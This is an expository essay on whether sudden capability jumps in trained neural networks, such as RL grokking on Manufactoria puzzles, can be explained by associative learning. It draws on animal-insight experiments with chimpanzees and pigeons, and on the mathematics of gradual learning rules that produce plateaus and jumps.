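# Whether sudden capability jumps in trained networks require more than associative learning

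## What is in dispute when a network suddenly solves a problem?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical connections, usually by a small amount at a time. Yet some networks fail at a task for most of their training, then quickly come to solve nearly every case of it, including new ones. Psychologists argued over similar jumps in animals a century ago. One side explained problem solving by associative learning, in which experience strengthens or weakens links between events, or between situations and actions. The other side held that some solutions come from insight, a sudden new way of seeing the problem. Neural networks have reopened the argument because the jumps occur even though engineers know exactly which rule changes the connections.

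Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a language model of about four billion connections on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game. The model had to write short programs that sort robots carrying strips of coloured tape, using only two kinds of instruction. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and branches according to what it was, and the other adds a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, a program must accept a tape if it contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. At first the model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers began by giving it partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 training steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs earned the reward. The rate then rose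 sharply, and the finished model solved nearly all of the 100 test puzzles, which it had not trained on.

The dispute is over whether many small corrections added up to the jump, or whether the model acquired something that association does not provide, such as a general procedure or a concept. The jump was not inevitable, since the model stayed at zero throughout on a harder family of puzzles with the same partial credit.

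### How a network learns

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result based on the sum. The first layer receives the input, the last layer gives the output, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is.

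For a single connection, the simplest error-correcting method is the delta rule:

change in *w* = α × (outcome − prediction) × input

Here *w* is the weight and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose a bell always comes before food. The bell counts as an input of 1 and the food as an outcome of 1, the weight starts at 0, and α is 0.2. The prediction is the weight times the input, so it starts at 0 and the error starts at 1. The first trial raises the weight to 0.2. The error is now 0.8, so the second trial adds 0.16 and brings the weight to 0.36. The third adds 0.128 and brings it to 0.488. Each gain is a fifth smaller than the one before, so improvement is largest on the first trial and this simplest case has no plateau.

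In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of conditioning that has the same form. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026), a philosopher's defence of a modest associationism, quotes Rescorla's judgement that the two rules are "virtually identical". In both, learning is driven by surprise rather than mere co-occurrence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* illustrates this with blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts a shock will learn nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already predicts the shock in full, so the error is zero and the weight for the sound doesn't change.

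Individual animals may not follow the smooth curve. C. R. Gallistel reanalysed data on animal learning and argued that each animal goes quickly from responding little to responding near its final level, that animals do this at different times, and that the gradual curve appears only when experimenters average over the group. If he is right, a single associative link with a constant learning rate describes even conditioning poorly.

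Networks with many layers need a more general method, gradient descent, which changes the weights by a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss. For one connection, with half the squared error as the loss, that step is exactly the delta rule. The training data don't specify what a hidden unit's output should be, so backpropagation works out the corrections by passing the error backwards through the connections. Take two weights in a row, *a* and then *b*, so that the prediction is *a* × *b* × input. The correction to *a* is α × error × *b* × input, and the correction to *b* is α × error × *a* × input. Each weight is corrected in proportion to how strongly changing it would affect the output. With both weights at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the first step moves the prediction only from 0.010 to about 0.014, and the second step adds slightly more than the first, so the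 early gains grow, whereas with a single connection they shrank from the start.

If *a* and *b* both began at zero, both corrections would be zero and the network would never learn, so engineers start from small random weights. The random starting point of a run is its seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed may learn at different times.

Backpropagation needs an error to pass back. In the first phase of training, a language model predicts the next word in ordinary text, and the error comes from comparing its prediction with the word that actually follows. Reinforcement learning gives the system less information. The system acts, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The idea descends from the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which holds that satisfying consequences strengthen the response that led to them. In the Manufactoria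 training, the model wrote 16 attempts at each puzzle, and the method favoured the attempts that scored better than the others. When all 16 fail, they score the same and the model has nothing to learn from, which is why the strict reward produced no progress without the earlier phase of partial credit.

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design built around attention. A transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it scores every earlier position, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and combines information from those positions in these proportions. In "Anna gave the book to Ben, and Ben thanked", a useful attention pattern gives "Anna" most of the total. Training sets the weights that produce the scores, but the shares change with every sentence, so the model can connect two names that never occurred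 together in its training data. Rothschild counts attention among the structures that go well beyond what the associationist psychologists had in mind.

### Three senses of "associative"

"Associative" can describe a system's learning rule, what the system has stored, or how it uses what it has stored on a new problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separable claims, and much of the dispute over networks comes from confusing them.

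A learning rule is associative if it adjusts links in response to experience. The delta rule clearly qualifies. Rothschild argues that gradient descent does too, because it is gradual, responds to error and works the same way for images, language and games. Storage is associative if it consists of bare links. For someone who has linked salt with pepper, the thought of one brings up the other, but the link contains no claim about how the two are related. The thought that a toucan is green is different because it ascribes a colour to a bird. In use, a train of thought is associative if each idea brings up the next because the two have occurred together before. Someone who reasons that the match is off, because it is raining and rain cancels matches, relies instead on the form of the argument and could reason the same way from premises about any subject.

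The way a system learns may be associative even if what it learns is not. If a child's father makes dinner whenever he comes home, the same repeated experience may leave the child with a bare link between father and dinner, or with the conditional belief that if he is home, dinner will come soon. Rothschild makes a similar claim about language models: "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associative." Others would extend the word to the product too. In the Manufactoria case, the training rule is public, but success rates do not show what the model stored. It might hold partial recipes for common colour sequences, or one method for tracking any sequence.

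### Three kinds of jump

The Manufactoria jump happened during the training of one network, as did grokking, the effect that gave such jumps their popular name. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts how Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The networks memorised their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, and only much later answered the new ones correctly. Sun and colleagues also call their result grokking, but their model did not grok in the strict sense, because it had no stage of memorisation and was failing on its training puzzles as well before the jump. A mathematical analysis, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), derives a similar plateau and rise for reinforcement learning on problems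 of increasing length. In that account, practice on shorter problems keeps improving the network's internal features after the reward for them has levelled off.

A jump between models of different sizes is a difference between separate networks that have already been trained. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 had some success on the medium-difficulty Manufactoria puzzles, while the other models they tested scored near zero. Such models differ in their data and training methods as well as in size, and comparing them does not show whether any of them improved suddenly during training.

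The remaining kind of sudden solution occurs within one answer, when a language model working through a long problem drops a failing approach and finds one that succeeds. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it writes, so the delta rule and its descendants can explain only how the model became capable of the switch. The classic reports of insight in apes are closer to this case than to a training run, because they describe an animal with years of experience facing one problem on one occasion.

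### The positions and what they predict

The zoologist Johan Lind is among those who think that association may suffice. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) finds it paradoxical that researchers in artificial intelligence credit associative learning with beating people at chess and Go, while researchers on animals dismiss it as too weak to explain flexible behaviour. With Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda, he had developed a model that adds a second memory to error correction. One memory holds the strength of each action in each situation, and the other holds the value of the situation itself, so an action can gain strength just by leading somewhere valuable. In simulations, this model reproduced the main patterns in two studies of planning by apes and ravens, while error correction on actions alone did not. This shows only that association could have produced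 the behaviour, and Lind claims no more than that. He also grants that such models cannot try out different outcomes mentally.

Wolfgang Köhler and the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how the mind organises parts into wholes, considered insight a distinct process. Köhler's chimpanzees would fail with familiar methods, stop trying, and sometimes return with a quite different method that worked at once. Thorndike had found only gradual improvement in cats and concluded the opposite. Insight and association are less distinct than either man supposed. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021), in *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, call it a misconception that insight excludes associative learning, because a sudden solution may depend on weak or distant associations that the animal formed earlier. They define insight by the way it reorganises existing knowledge.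 In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks with one gradual learning rule and no special mechanism for insight. The networks switched strategy abruptly, after a delay, and only in some cases, much as people did on the same task. This comparison covers behaviour, not what an insight feels like.

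A further group holds that solutions that carry over to new cases require structure or concepts. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. Both thoughts contain the same three ideas, so links among the ideas cannot explain the difference, and something must assign the roles. On a structural account, a network's capability likewise jumps when it has acquired an organised procedure or representation in place of separate links. On a conceptual account, it must also have general concepts such as cause, support or sameness. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued similarly in 2017 that people learn from few examples because they build causal models out of reusable parts. The need for structure does not by itself count against networks, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lake and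 Marco Baroni later trained networks on many related tasks and found that the networks could interpret new combinations of familiar elements.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2023, mainly about jumps between models of different sizes. A strict scoring method can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% then raises the rate of complete success from about 11% to about 60%. The Manufactoria study used a strict score of this type, a reward given only for passing every test.

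The positions lead to different expectations about how suddenly ability rises, how far it transfers, and whether a learner succeeds on its first attempt at a new problem.

| Position | Suddenness | Transfer | First-attempt success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association suffices | Possible, if links learned earlier combine | Weakens as new problems resemble old ones less | Only where existing links favour the right action |
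| Insight is a distinct process | Expected, often after a period of failure | Good where the same new view of the problem fits | Expected, without trial and error on that problem |
| Structure is needed | Expected once the procedure works as a whole | Reaches every case the procedure covers, including new combinations | Expected within that range |
| Concepts are needed | Possible once the learner has the concept | Reaches problems that look different but share the principle | Expected even with unfamiliar materials |
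| Measurement makes the jump | Shrinks or vanishes under graded scoring | No specific prediction | Rises steadily if partial success counts |

A sharp curve is compatible with all but the last of these positions, so its shape seldom shows which one is right. Transfer to new problems is a better test if those problems differ enough from the training problems. The 100 test puzzles in the Manufactoria study came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles. An associationist can attribute the model's success on the test puzzles to their resemblance to the training puzzles, while a defender of structure can attribute it to a general method for finding sequences.

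## Can habits learned separately combine into a sudden solution?

Psychologists who study animals can control the gap between training and test more tightly than the Manufactoria study did. They can teach an animal the parts of a solution separately, make sure it has never been rewarded for putting them together, and then film its first encounter with the whole problem. They adopted this method only after decades of argument about animals whose past experience nobody had recorded.

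### Cats, chimpanzees and earlier experience

Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by working a simple device, such as a loop of string. A cat would scratch and bite at whatever it could reach until it happened to work the device, and over many trials it escaped sooner. According to Clark's (2019) history of these puzzle boxes, Thorndike was looking for the origins of human mental faculties in other animals. He found no act that even looked like reasoning, and he subtitled his *Animal Intelligence* (1898) *An Experimental Study of the Associative Processes in Animals*.

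Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917. He set problems that the animal could see as a whole, blocking the direct way to food but leaving a roundabout way open. In the best-known case, described in *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925), he hung fruit out of reach of six chimpanzees in a room that also contained a wooden box. All six jumped for the fruit and ignored the box. One of them, Sultan, soon gave up jumping and paced about. Then he stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the fruit, climbed up and tore the fruit down. About five minutes had passed since Köhler hung the fruit, but only a few seconds passed between Sultan's pause at the box and his first bite. The next day Köhler put the box five metres away, and Sultan fetched it as soon as he had taken in the scene.

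A younger chimpanzee, Koko, had a harder time. On his first test he spent most of a quarter of an hour jumping and throwing his rope at the fruit. Several times he pushed the box slightly while looking up at the fruit. When Köhler added a piece of orange, Koko dragged the box three metres in one movement and climbed on it. A few minutes later Köhler hung the fruit in a new place. Koko dragged the box most of the way there, stopped a quarter of a metre short, looked confused and began knocking the box about in a rage. In tests over the next ten days he attacked the box or stared at it, but never used it. He solved the problem again 19 days after his first success, and from then on he kept the solution.

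Koko's record is hard for both sides to explain. If he had understood what the box was for, it is odd that he lost the idea within minutes. If the fruit had only strengthened his habit of dragging the box, he should have become more likely to drag it on the following days, but he did not. Köhler thought the episode was more informative than a smooth success would have been.

The apes' behaviour after they had mastered the box is clearer evidence of a general idea. They climbed on tables, ladders, stones, tins, blocks of wood and coils of wire. Sultan pulled the keeper by the hand until he stood under the fruit, then climbed onto his shoulder, and the apes later tried to use one another in the same way. A keeper looks nothing like a box, but both can raise an ape off the ground. Still, chimpanzees climb on all sorts of things from infancy, so the apes may already have had climbing habits that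 needed little extending.

Nobody knew what the chimpanzee Sultan had done with boxes before he came to Köhler. Koko, another chimpanzee, had pushed his box about and sat on it about an hour before his first test. In 1945 Herbert Birch examined the role of such experience in chimpanzees that had to use sticks to get food. *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon* (Colin and Belpaeme, 2019) cites his work as evidence that chimpanzees could not solve insight problems until they had played freely with the objects involved. That rules out a solution created from nothing, but still allows for insight as Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg use the word, to mean a reorganisation of what the animal already knows.

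The answer depends largely on how insight is defined. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, observes that researchers who study animals generally take insight to involve something other than association, while those who study people rely heavily on the "aha" experience, which an ape cannot report. If association explains a sudden solution, the solution is not insight by the animal researchers' definition, but by the other definition association might explain how a real insight comes about.

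### Pigeons with a known history

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, chose pigeons for a version of Köhler's box problem because the birds do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on things to reach other things. They used food to teach each bird to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which they kept moving. When the spot was absent, pushing earned nothing, and the birds stopped doing it. In separate sessions, each bird learned to climb onto a box fixed to the floor and peck a model banana overhead. The experimenters also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping or flying at it. No bird had ever earned food by pushing a box with the banana in view.

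For the test, the experimenters hung the banana out of reach, put a loose box elsewhere in the chamber and left out the green spot. The first three birds each stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each bird began pushing the box towards the banana, correcting the direction as it went. It stopped underneath, climbed up and pecked the banana. Each took less than two minutes. A fourth took 24 minutes, but bright filming lights had disturbed it, and it needed just under four minutes once the experimenters dimmed them.

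Seven more birds had different training, which shows how much each part contributed:

| Training before the test | Birds | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Push to the spot; climb and peck; stop jumping and flying | 4 | All solved it |
| Push to the spot; climb and peck; still jumping and flying | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana first, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Push in any direction; climb and peck | 2 | Pushed the box aimlessly; one reached the right place after more than 14 minutes |
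| Climb and peck only | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Peck only | 2 | Stretched towards the banana, then gave up |

The groups are tiny, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the separate habits supplied the parts of the solution. According to Epstein and colleagues, the sight of the banana and the box at first prompted competing actions, which made the bird look puzzled. Attempts to reach the banana soon died out because they had failed before, so the bird turned to the box and began to push. Once the box stood beneath the banana, the bird faced the scene in which it had learned to climb and peck. They called this process, in which one habit creates the conditions for the next, automatic chaining. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) later reported a longer case, in which the box stood behind a door and a single bird quickly combined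 door-opening with the other skills.

On this account, the bird could solve the problem without knowing what the box is for. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested whether it has that knowledge. They first repeated the original experiment with two new birds, neither of which received food during any test. One bird failed. It pushed the box around the arena for 20 minutes, often passing near the banana. The researchers realised they had never taught it to stop pushing when the target was absent. After further training that included this step and a two-second wait for food, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds. The other bird had the fuller training from the start and took 166 seconds on its first test.

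The birds also solved the problem with a red box that they had stood on but never pushed, but they took longer, at 470 and 586 seconds. Generalisation by resemblance predicts such a delay, because a habit should weaken as the object changes, although the delay alone does not rule out some grasp of what boxes can do.

Cook and Fowler then gave the birds two boxes at once. Both were blue, and the birds had learned to push both to a target. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt spikes that kept a bird from standing on it. A bird that worked from means to ends, choosing an object for what it makes possible, should have ignored the spiked box. One bird moved both boxes around and never reached the banana in two tests. The other reached it in all three of its tests, in 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but it pushed both boxes and in one test spent most of its effort on the spiked one.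 With the flat box alone, the same bird had taken 24 seconds. It could also tell the boxes apart, since it learned within one session to push only the spiked box when pushing the flat one earned no food.

The result fits chaining well, because two boxes with equal histories of reward should attract equal effort. It is weaker evidence against any understanding in pigeons. These birds had learned to stand on boxes of other colours but never on the flat blue one, so they may have lacked the experience to judge it. Cook and Fowler accept that practice standing on the flat box might have led the birds to choose it, but they think the need for such direct experience supports their case.

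A similar doubt applies to a standard test of insight in birds, in which food hangs from a long string and the bird must pull up a length, hold it with a foot, and pull again. Some birds do this without training. Alex Taylor and colleagues, who worked with New Caledonian crows, argued that the crows need not plan the sequence. Each pull brings the food closer, and seeing it approach may be enough to reward the pull. The commentary *Animal Cognition: An End to Insight?* (2013) likewise suggests that birds may rely on this immediate feedback rather than mental simulation. If so, the behavior looks planned even though each step depends only on the visible result of the last. This explanation predicts that birds will have trouble when the first few pulls don't move the food.

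### How value passes back along a chain

Crows see the food move, but many useful actions bring no visible progress towards a reward. A simple delta rule for actions cannot explain how an animal learns to pick up a tool now that will earn food an hour later, because picking it up never produces food directly. Lind solves this with the second memory in his model, which holds the learned value of a situation or, in his terms, a stimulus. After an animal meets a stimulus, acts, and arrives at another stimulus, both memories change:

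change in action value = α × (inborn value of next stimulus + learned value of next stimulus − action value)

change in stimulus value = α × (inborn value of next stimulus + learned value of next stimulus − stimulus value)

Here α is the learning rate, as in the delta rule. Food has an inborn value, but a tube or an apparatus can only acquire a learned one. Animal trainers use the same effect when they sound a click before each piece of food. The click becomes rewarding, and a rabbit will learn to do things that produce only clicks.

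Suppose an ape must take a tube and then use it on an apparatus to get a reward, so the chain is tube, take tube, apparatus, use tube, reward. The learning rate is 0.5, the reward has an inborn value of 1, all other values start at 0, and the ape updates its memories in the order in which the steps occur. On the first trial, taking the tube leads to an apparatus whose value is still 0, so the value of taking the tube stays at 0. Using the tube then leads to the reward, which raises the values of both that action and the apparatus to 0.5. On the second trial, taking the tube leads to an apparatus worth 0.5, so the value of taking the tube rises by half the difference, to 0.25. Later in the same trial, the value of the apparatus rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the value of taking the tube therefore rises by half of 0.75 − 0.25, to 0.5.

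| After trial | Value of taking the tube | Learned value of the apparatus | Value of using the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Taking the tube gains value although no reward directly follows it. Without the second equation, the apparatus would never gain value, and the value of taking the tube would stay at 0 however many trials the ape had. The table also shows that, with these starting values and this order of updating, value moves back only one step per trial, so the first action in a ten-step chain would gain nothing until the tenth successful trial.

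The model also needs a rule for choosing actions. Lind makes the probability of each action proportional to *e*^(β*v*), where *v* is the action's value and β sets how strongly the animal favours its best option. With β at 1, if taking the tube is worth 3 and taking each of three useless objects is worth 1, the animal takes the tube about 71% of the time. If all four are worth the same, it takes the tube 25% of the time, as it would by chance.

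Lind applied the model to two studies that had been presented as evidence of planning in animals. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward with a tube or a hook. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the working tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room and could use the chosen object only when it returned, 1 or 14 hours later. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to put a stone into an apparatus and to hand a bottle cap to a person. The ravens chose among objects in the same way and usually had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours. In some tests they could take a small piece of food immediately instead of the tool.

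Lind simulated 500 animals. Every action started with the same value, the learning rate was 0.2, and the main reward was worth 6 and the small one 2. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had, because they had more practice and had learned beforehand that the other objects earned nothing. Performance rose and fell across most of the tests much as it had in the real animals. The simulated ravens passed up the small reward because the stone and the bottle cap had acquired higher values. When Lind removed stimulus values from the model, they increasingly took the small reward. The model therefore reproduced what the raven study had called self-control without a separate faculty for it.

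The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and it fit worst on the ape test that Mulcahy and Call had designed to exclude simple conditioning. In that test, an ape received the reward just for returning with the hook, without using it. The two new apes in Lind's data brought back the right tool on 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the simulation predicted. Mulcahy and Call took such poor performance as evidence that the other apes had planned to use their tools. Lind replies that the long gap between picking up the hook and receiving the food made the connection hard to learn. The data come from too few animals to support either reading strongly.

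The simulations also make several assumptions. The simulated animals already know how to hold objects, move between rooms and deal with the experimenters. They keep what they have learned over any delay, which is reasonable for long-term memory but means that a 17-hour wait barely affects their performance. The raven study did not report how much experience its birds had with the useless objects, so Lind assumed five encounters. Both the real and the simulated animals could also earn rewards during the tests, so they kept learning while being tested. Lind recommends testing without rewards, so that the animals' choices reflect only what they had learned before.

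Lind concludes that nobody can rule out association, which is a fair criticism of anyone who treats planning as proved. But an ape that imagined its return to the apparatus would also choose the tube, so that choice doesn't rule out planning either. Deciding between the two explanations requires an experiment in which they predict different choices, such as Cook and Fowler's experiment with two boxes.

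Lind and Vinken (2021), in *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior in non-human animals?*, applied the same approach to a wider range of animal psychology tests. Their model could solve the tasks if the animal's senses and movements were good enough to support the learning. In one test it succeeded only after they added a short-term trace memory, a brief record of something no longer present. The addition is plausible, since animals do remember recent events, but it means the learning rule alone did not solve every test. They, too, conclude that association remains a possible general explanation, and they attribute much of the difference between species to perception, movement and the urge to explore.

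### The first attempt

Epstein's pigeons are a harder test for an associative model than the tool-choosing apes, because the pigeons had to produce a chain of actions they had never completed, while the apes had practised taking and using the tube before the test. Colin and Belpaeme gave the pigeons' problem to programs that acted as artificial pigeons in a simulated chamber ten squares wide. Each program received an image of the whole chamber and could walk or peck in four directions, or jump on or off the box. A peck moved the box somewhat unpredictably, as it does for a real bird.

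Their learning method joins Lind's idea of valued situations to neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates how much reward a situation promises. Another, the actor, chooses what to do. After each action the program computes an error:

error = reward + 0.9 × value of the new situation − value of the old one

A positive error means that the action led to a better situation than expected. The critic then raises its estimate for the old situation, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. The factor 0.9 makes distant rewards count for less. Gradient descent updates both networks, which can respond similarly to similar images. Lind's equations, as they stand, attach a value to each named stimulus separately, so they do not explain why what a bird learned about a green spot should carry over to a banana.

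Colin and Belpaeme compared three groups of 20 programs. One group learned the separate skills, starting with the box next to the spot and moving on to longer distances, until it succeeded 90% of the time. Another reached the same standard and then practised for 150,000 more steps. The third had no preparation. All three groups then attempted the full banana problem repeatedly, with the box and banana in new places, and kept learning from the reward.

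Both prepared groups learned the full problem much faster than the unprepared one. The first group usually improved quickly. In the over-trained group, many programs performed poorly for a period and then improved rapidly, and some took far longer than others. Colin and Belpaeme compare this impasse to how a person's practised method can block a better one. When performance improved, the critic's estimate of success also jumped, which they liken to people's sudden sense of being close to an answer. They suspect that the programs had begun to treat the banana as if it were the green spot and could then use the skills they had already learned, but they did not look inside the networks to check.

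Few of the programs solved the problem at the first attempt, whereas the real pigeons in Epstein's study solved it within minutes. The programs' improvement was sudden only in comparison with learning from nothing, and it came through trial and error on the problem that was supposed to require insight. This counts against the idea that a standard error-correcting learner with the right separate habits will simply combine them. It does not show that association cannot combine them, because the programs started as blank networks, whereas an adult pigeon has spent its life finding its way among objects. Colin and Belpaeme suggest several remedies, including faster learning from limited experience and an internal model for trying out actions before taking them. An internal model would take the explanation beyond Lind's equations, which do not include mental trial and error.

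Chaining explains why the pigeons climbed the box once it was beneath the banana, because that scene was already a cue to climb, but it doesn't explain how they pushed the box in the right direction. The scene may also have been valuable to the birds, but in Lind's equations its value can strengthen a push only after the push has produced it. That value therefore can't guide a bird that has never pushed a box there before. Yet in Cook and Fowler's successful tests with one box, all of one bird's pushes brought the box closer to the banana, as did 86% of the other's.

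Epstein and colleagues admitted that they did not know why their birds pushed the box towards the banana. They suspected that the birds had generalised from the spot to the banana because both had become associated with food, even though the two look different. Birds that had learned to push towards the spot but not to peck the banana ignored the banana in the test, then pushed the box towards it after they learned to peck it. That supports generalisation, but a bird that foresaw how it could use the box would behave the same way, since it would have no reason to bring the box to a banana that meant nothing to it. Cook and Fowler propose a test that could separate the two explanations, in which two places in the arena have the same history of reward but only one lies beneath the banana. If reward history guides the first push, a bird should have trouble choosing between them, while a bird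 that foresees that the box will let it reach the banana should push it there.

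## Can a gradual learning rule produce a sudden jump?

Psychologists argued over this question in the 1930s, using a simpler task than the box-and-banana problem. In discrimination learning, an animal chooses between two boxes, and only the box with a certain cue, such as a white card, contains food. A rat may do no better than chance for many trials and then improve quickly. Karl Lashley suspected that such a rat follows a pattern even before it improves, such as always going left or alternating between the sides. He thought that the correct association forms very quickly once the rat responds to the cue, and that earlier practice contributes nothing to it. In *Hypothesis versus chance in the pre-solution period in sensory discrimination-learning*, Krechevsky gave evidence that rats do behave systematically before they succeed, trying one solution after another until they find the right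 one.

Kenneth Spence thought that association could explain sudden solutions to discrimination problems. In *Gradual versus sudden solution of discrimination problems by chimpanzees* (1938), he replied to Köhler's claim that such solutions come from a reorganisation of what the animal perceives. He objected that calling this insight was "merely to restate the problem in new terms", because nobody had explained how insight makes learning sudden. He admitted that association theorists had no satisfactory explanation either, but saw no reason why they could not find one.

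In Spence's theory, each rewarded choice strengthens the animal's tendency to approach the correct cue. The animal masters the task when that tendency exceeds its tendency to approach the wrong cue by enough to outweigh its other preferences, such as for one of the food boxes. Suppose a rat prefers the left box by ten units, and each trial adds one unit to its preference for the correct white card over the black one. At first the rat always goes left, and it is right half the time because the white card is on the left in half the trials. Once its preference for the white card passes ten units, the rat follows that card everywhere and is always right. Its score jumps from 50% to 100%, although the preference has grown by the same amount on every trial. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024) lists the derivation of "seemingly sudden solutions" from continuous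 learning among his early contributions.

If an experimenter moved the food to the black card while the rat was still choosing at chance, Lashley would expect no delay in learning, because the rat had not yet learned anything about the cards. Spence would expect the rat to take longer, because it had built up a tendency to approach what was now the wrong card. In a network, researchers can measure and change the strength of such tendencies directly, even when they don't yet show in behavior. They have also found that in a network with more than one layer, this strength can grow slowly at first and then much faster, which is a second cause of sudden jumps.

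### Two weights in a row

The smallest network that behaves this way is the one with two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, whose prediction is *a* × *b* × input. Let the input be 1 and the correct output be *s*. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous change, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

Time *t* is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 one unit of time is 100 steps. Now write *u* for the product *ab*, which is the network's prediction. By the product rule, *u* changes at the rate (*a*² + *b*²)(*s* − *u*). Weights that start equal stay equal, because they receive equal corrections. In that case *a*² and *b*² are both the same as *u*, and the equation becomes:

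d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

The term in brackets is the error, as in the delta rule. The extra factor of *u* makes growth depend on how much the network has already learned. While *u* is tiny and *s* is 1, *u* doubles about every 0.35 units of time, like money earning compound interest. Doubling from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes about as long as doubling from 0.01 to 0.02, and neither change would be easy to notice in the network's performance. As *u* approaches *s*, the error shrinks and growth slows down again. The result is an S-shaped curve, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, give in full:

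*u*(*t*) = *s* *e*^(2*st*) / (*e*^(2*st*) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀)

Here *u*₀ is the starting value of *u*. When the correct output is 1, the formula gives the times below. The first row is for a single weight trained with the delta rule.

| Starting weights | Time to 10% of the solution | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight at 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Two weights at 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
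| Two weights at 0.01 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Two weights at 0.0001 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes the same time in every row. The second weight only delays the start of the rise, which looks sudden compared with that delay.

With two weights, making the starting weights a hundred times smaller only doubles the delay. Adding a third weight to the row lengthens the delay much more, because the correction to each weight is then proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, the network reaches half the solution at about *t* = 99, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.0 units of time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network appears to fail for nearly 10,000 steps and then makes most of its progress in about 200, although the learning rule stays the same throughout.

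The delay also depends on the relative sizes of the two layers' starting weights. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0.0001, the network's first prediction is 0.0001, the same as when both weights start at 0.01. But *a*² + *b*² is about 1 from the beginning, so the prediction starts to rise at once and reaches half its final value at about *t* = 0.6 instead of 4.6. Both networks start and end with the same prediction, but only the one with equal starting weights has a plateau. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives the S-shaped curve and the curve without a plateau as limits of a single formula for two-layer linear networks.

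### From two weights to a whole network

Saxe and colleagues worked out the same mathematics for deep linear networks, which have several layers of units that only add up weighted signals. Such a network can't compute anything that a single layer of weights couldn't, so its plateaus and jumps can't come from gaining a more powerful kind of computation.

Training data usually contain many regularities. Saxe and colleagues divide them mathematically into modes, each of which links a group of inputs to a group of outputs with a certain strength, *s*. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the modes from interfering, the network learns each mode along its own S-shaped curve, in a time roughly proportional to 1/*s*. It therefore learns stronger regularities earlier. In a simulation with 32 items and 1,000 features, the formula closely matched linear networks that began with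 small random weights, and it was a reasonable approximation for a network with nonlinear units. Saxe and colleagues caution that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this result to explain why children learn broad categories before narrow ones. In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as whether each can move or has petals. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. For a while the network increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has begun to separate animals from plants but not yet fish from birds. This prediction weakens once it learns to tell fish from birds.

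Children make similar mistakes, such as believing that worms have bones. Critics of associationism have cited these mistakes because a learner that steadily accumulated facts about each thing should not make them. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network never makes them, since each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value. The criticism therefore holds for direct links between things and their properties, but not for error-correcting learning in general.

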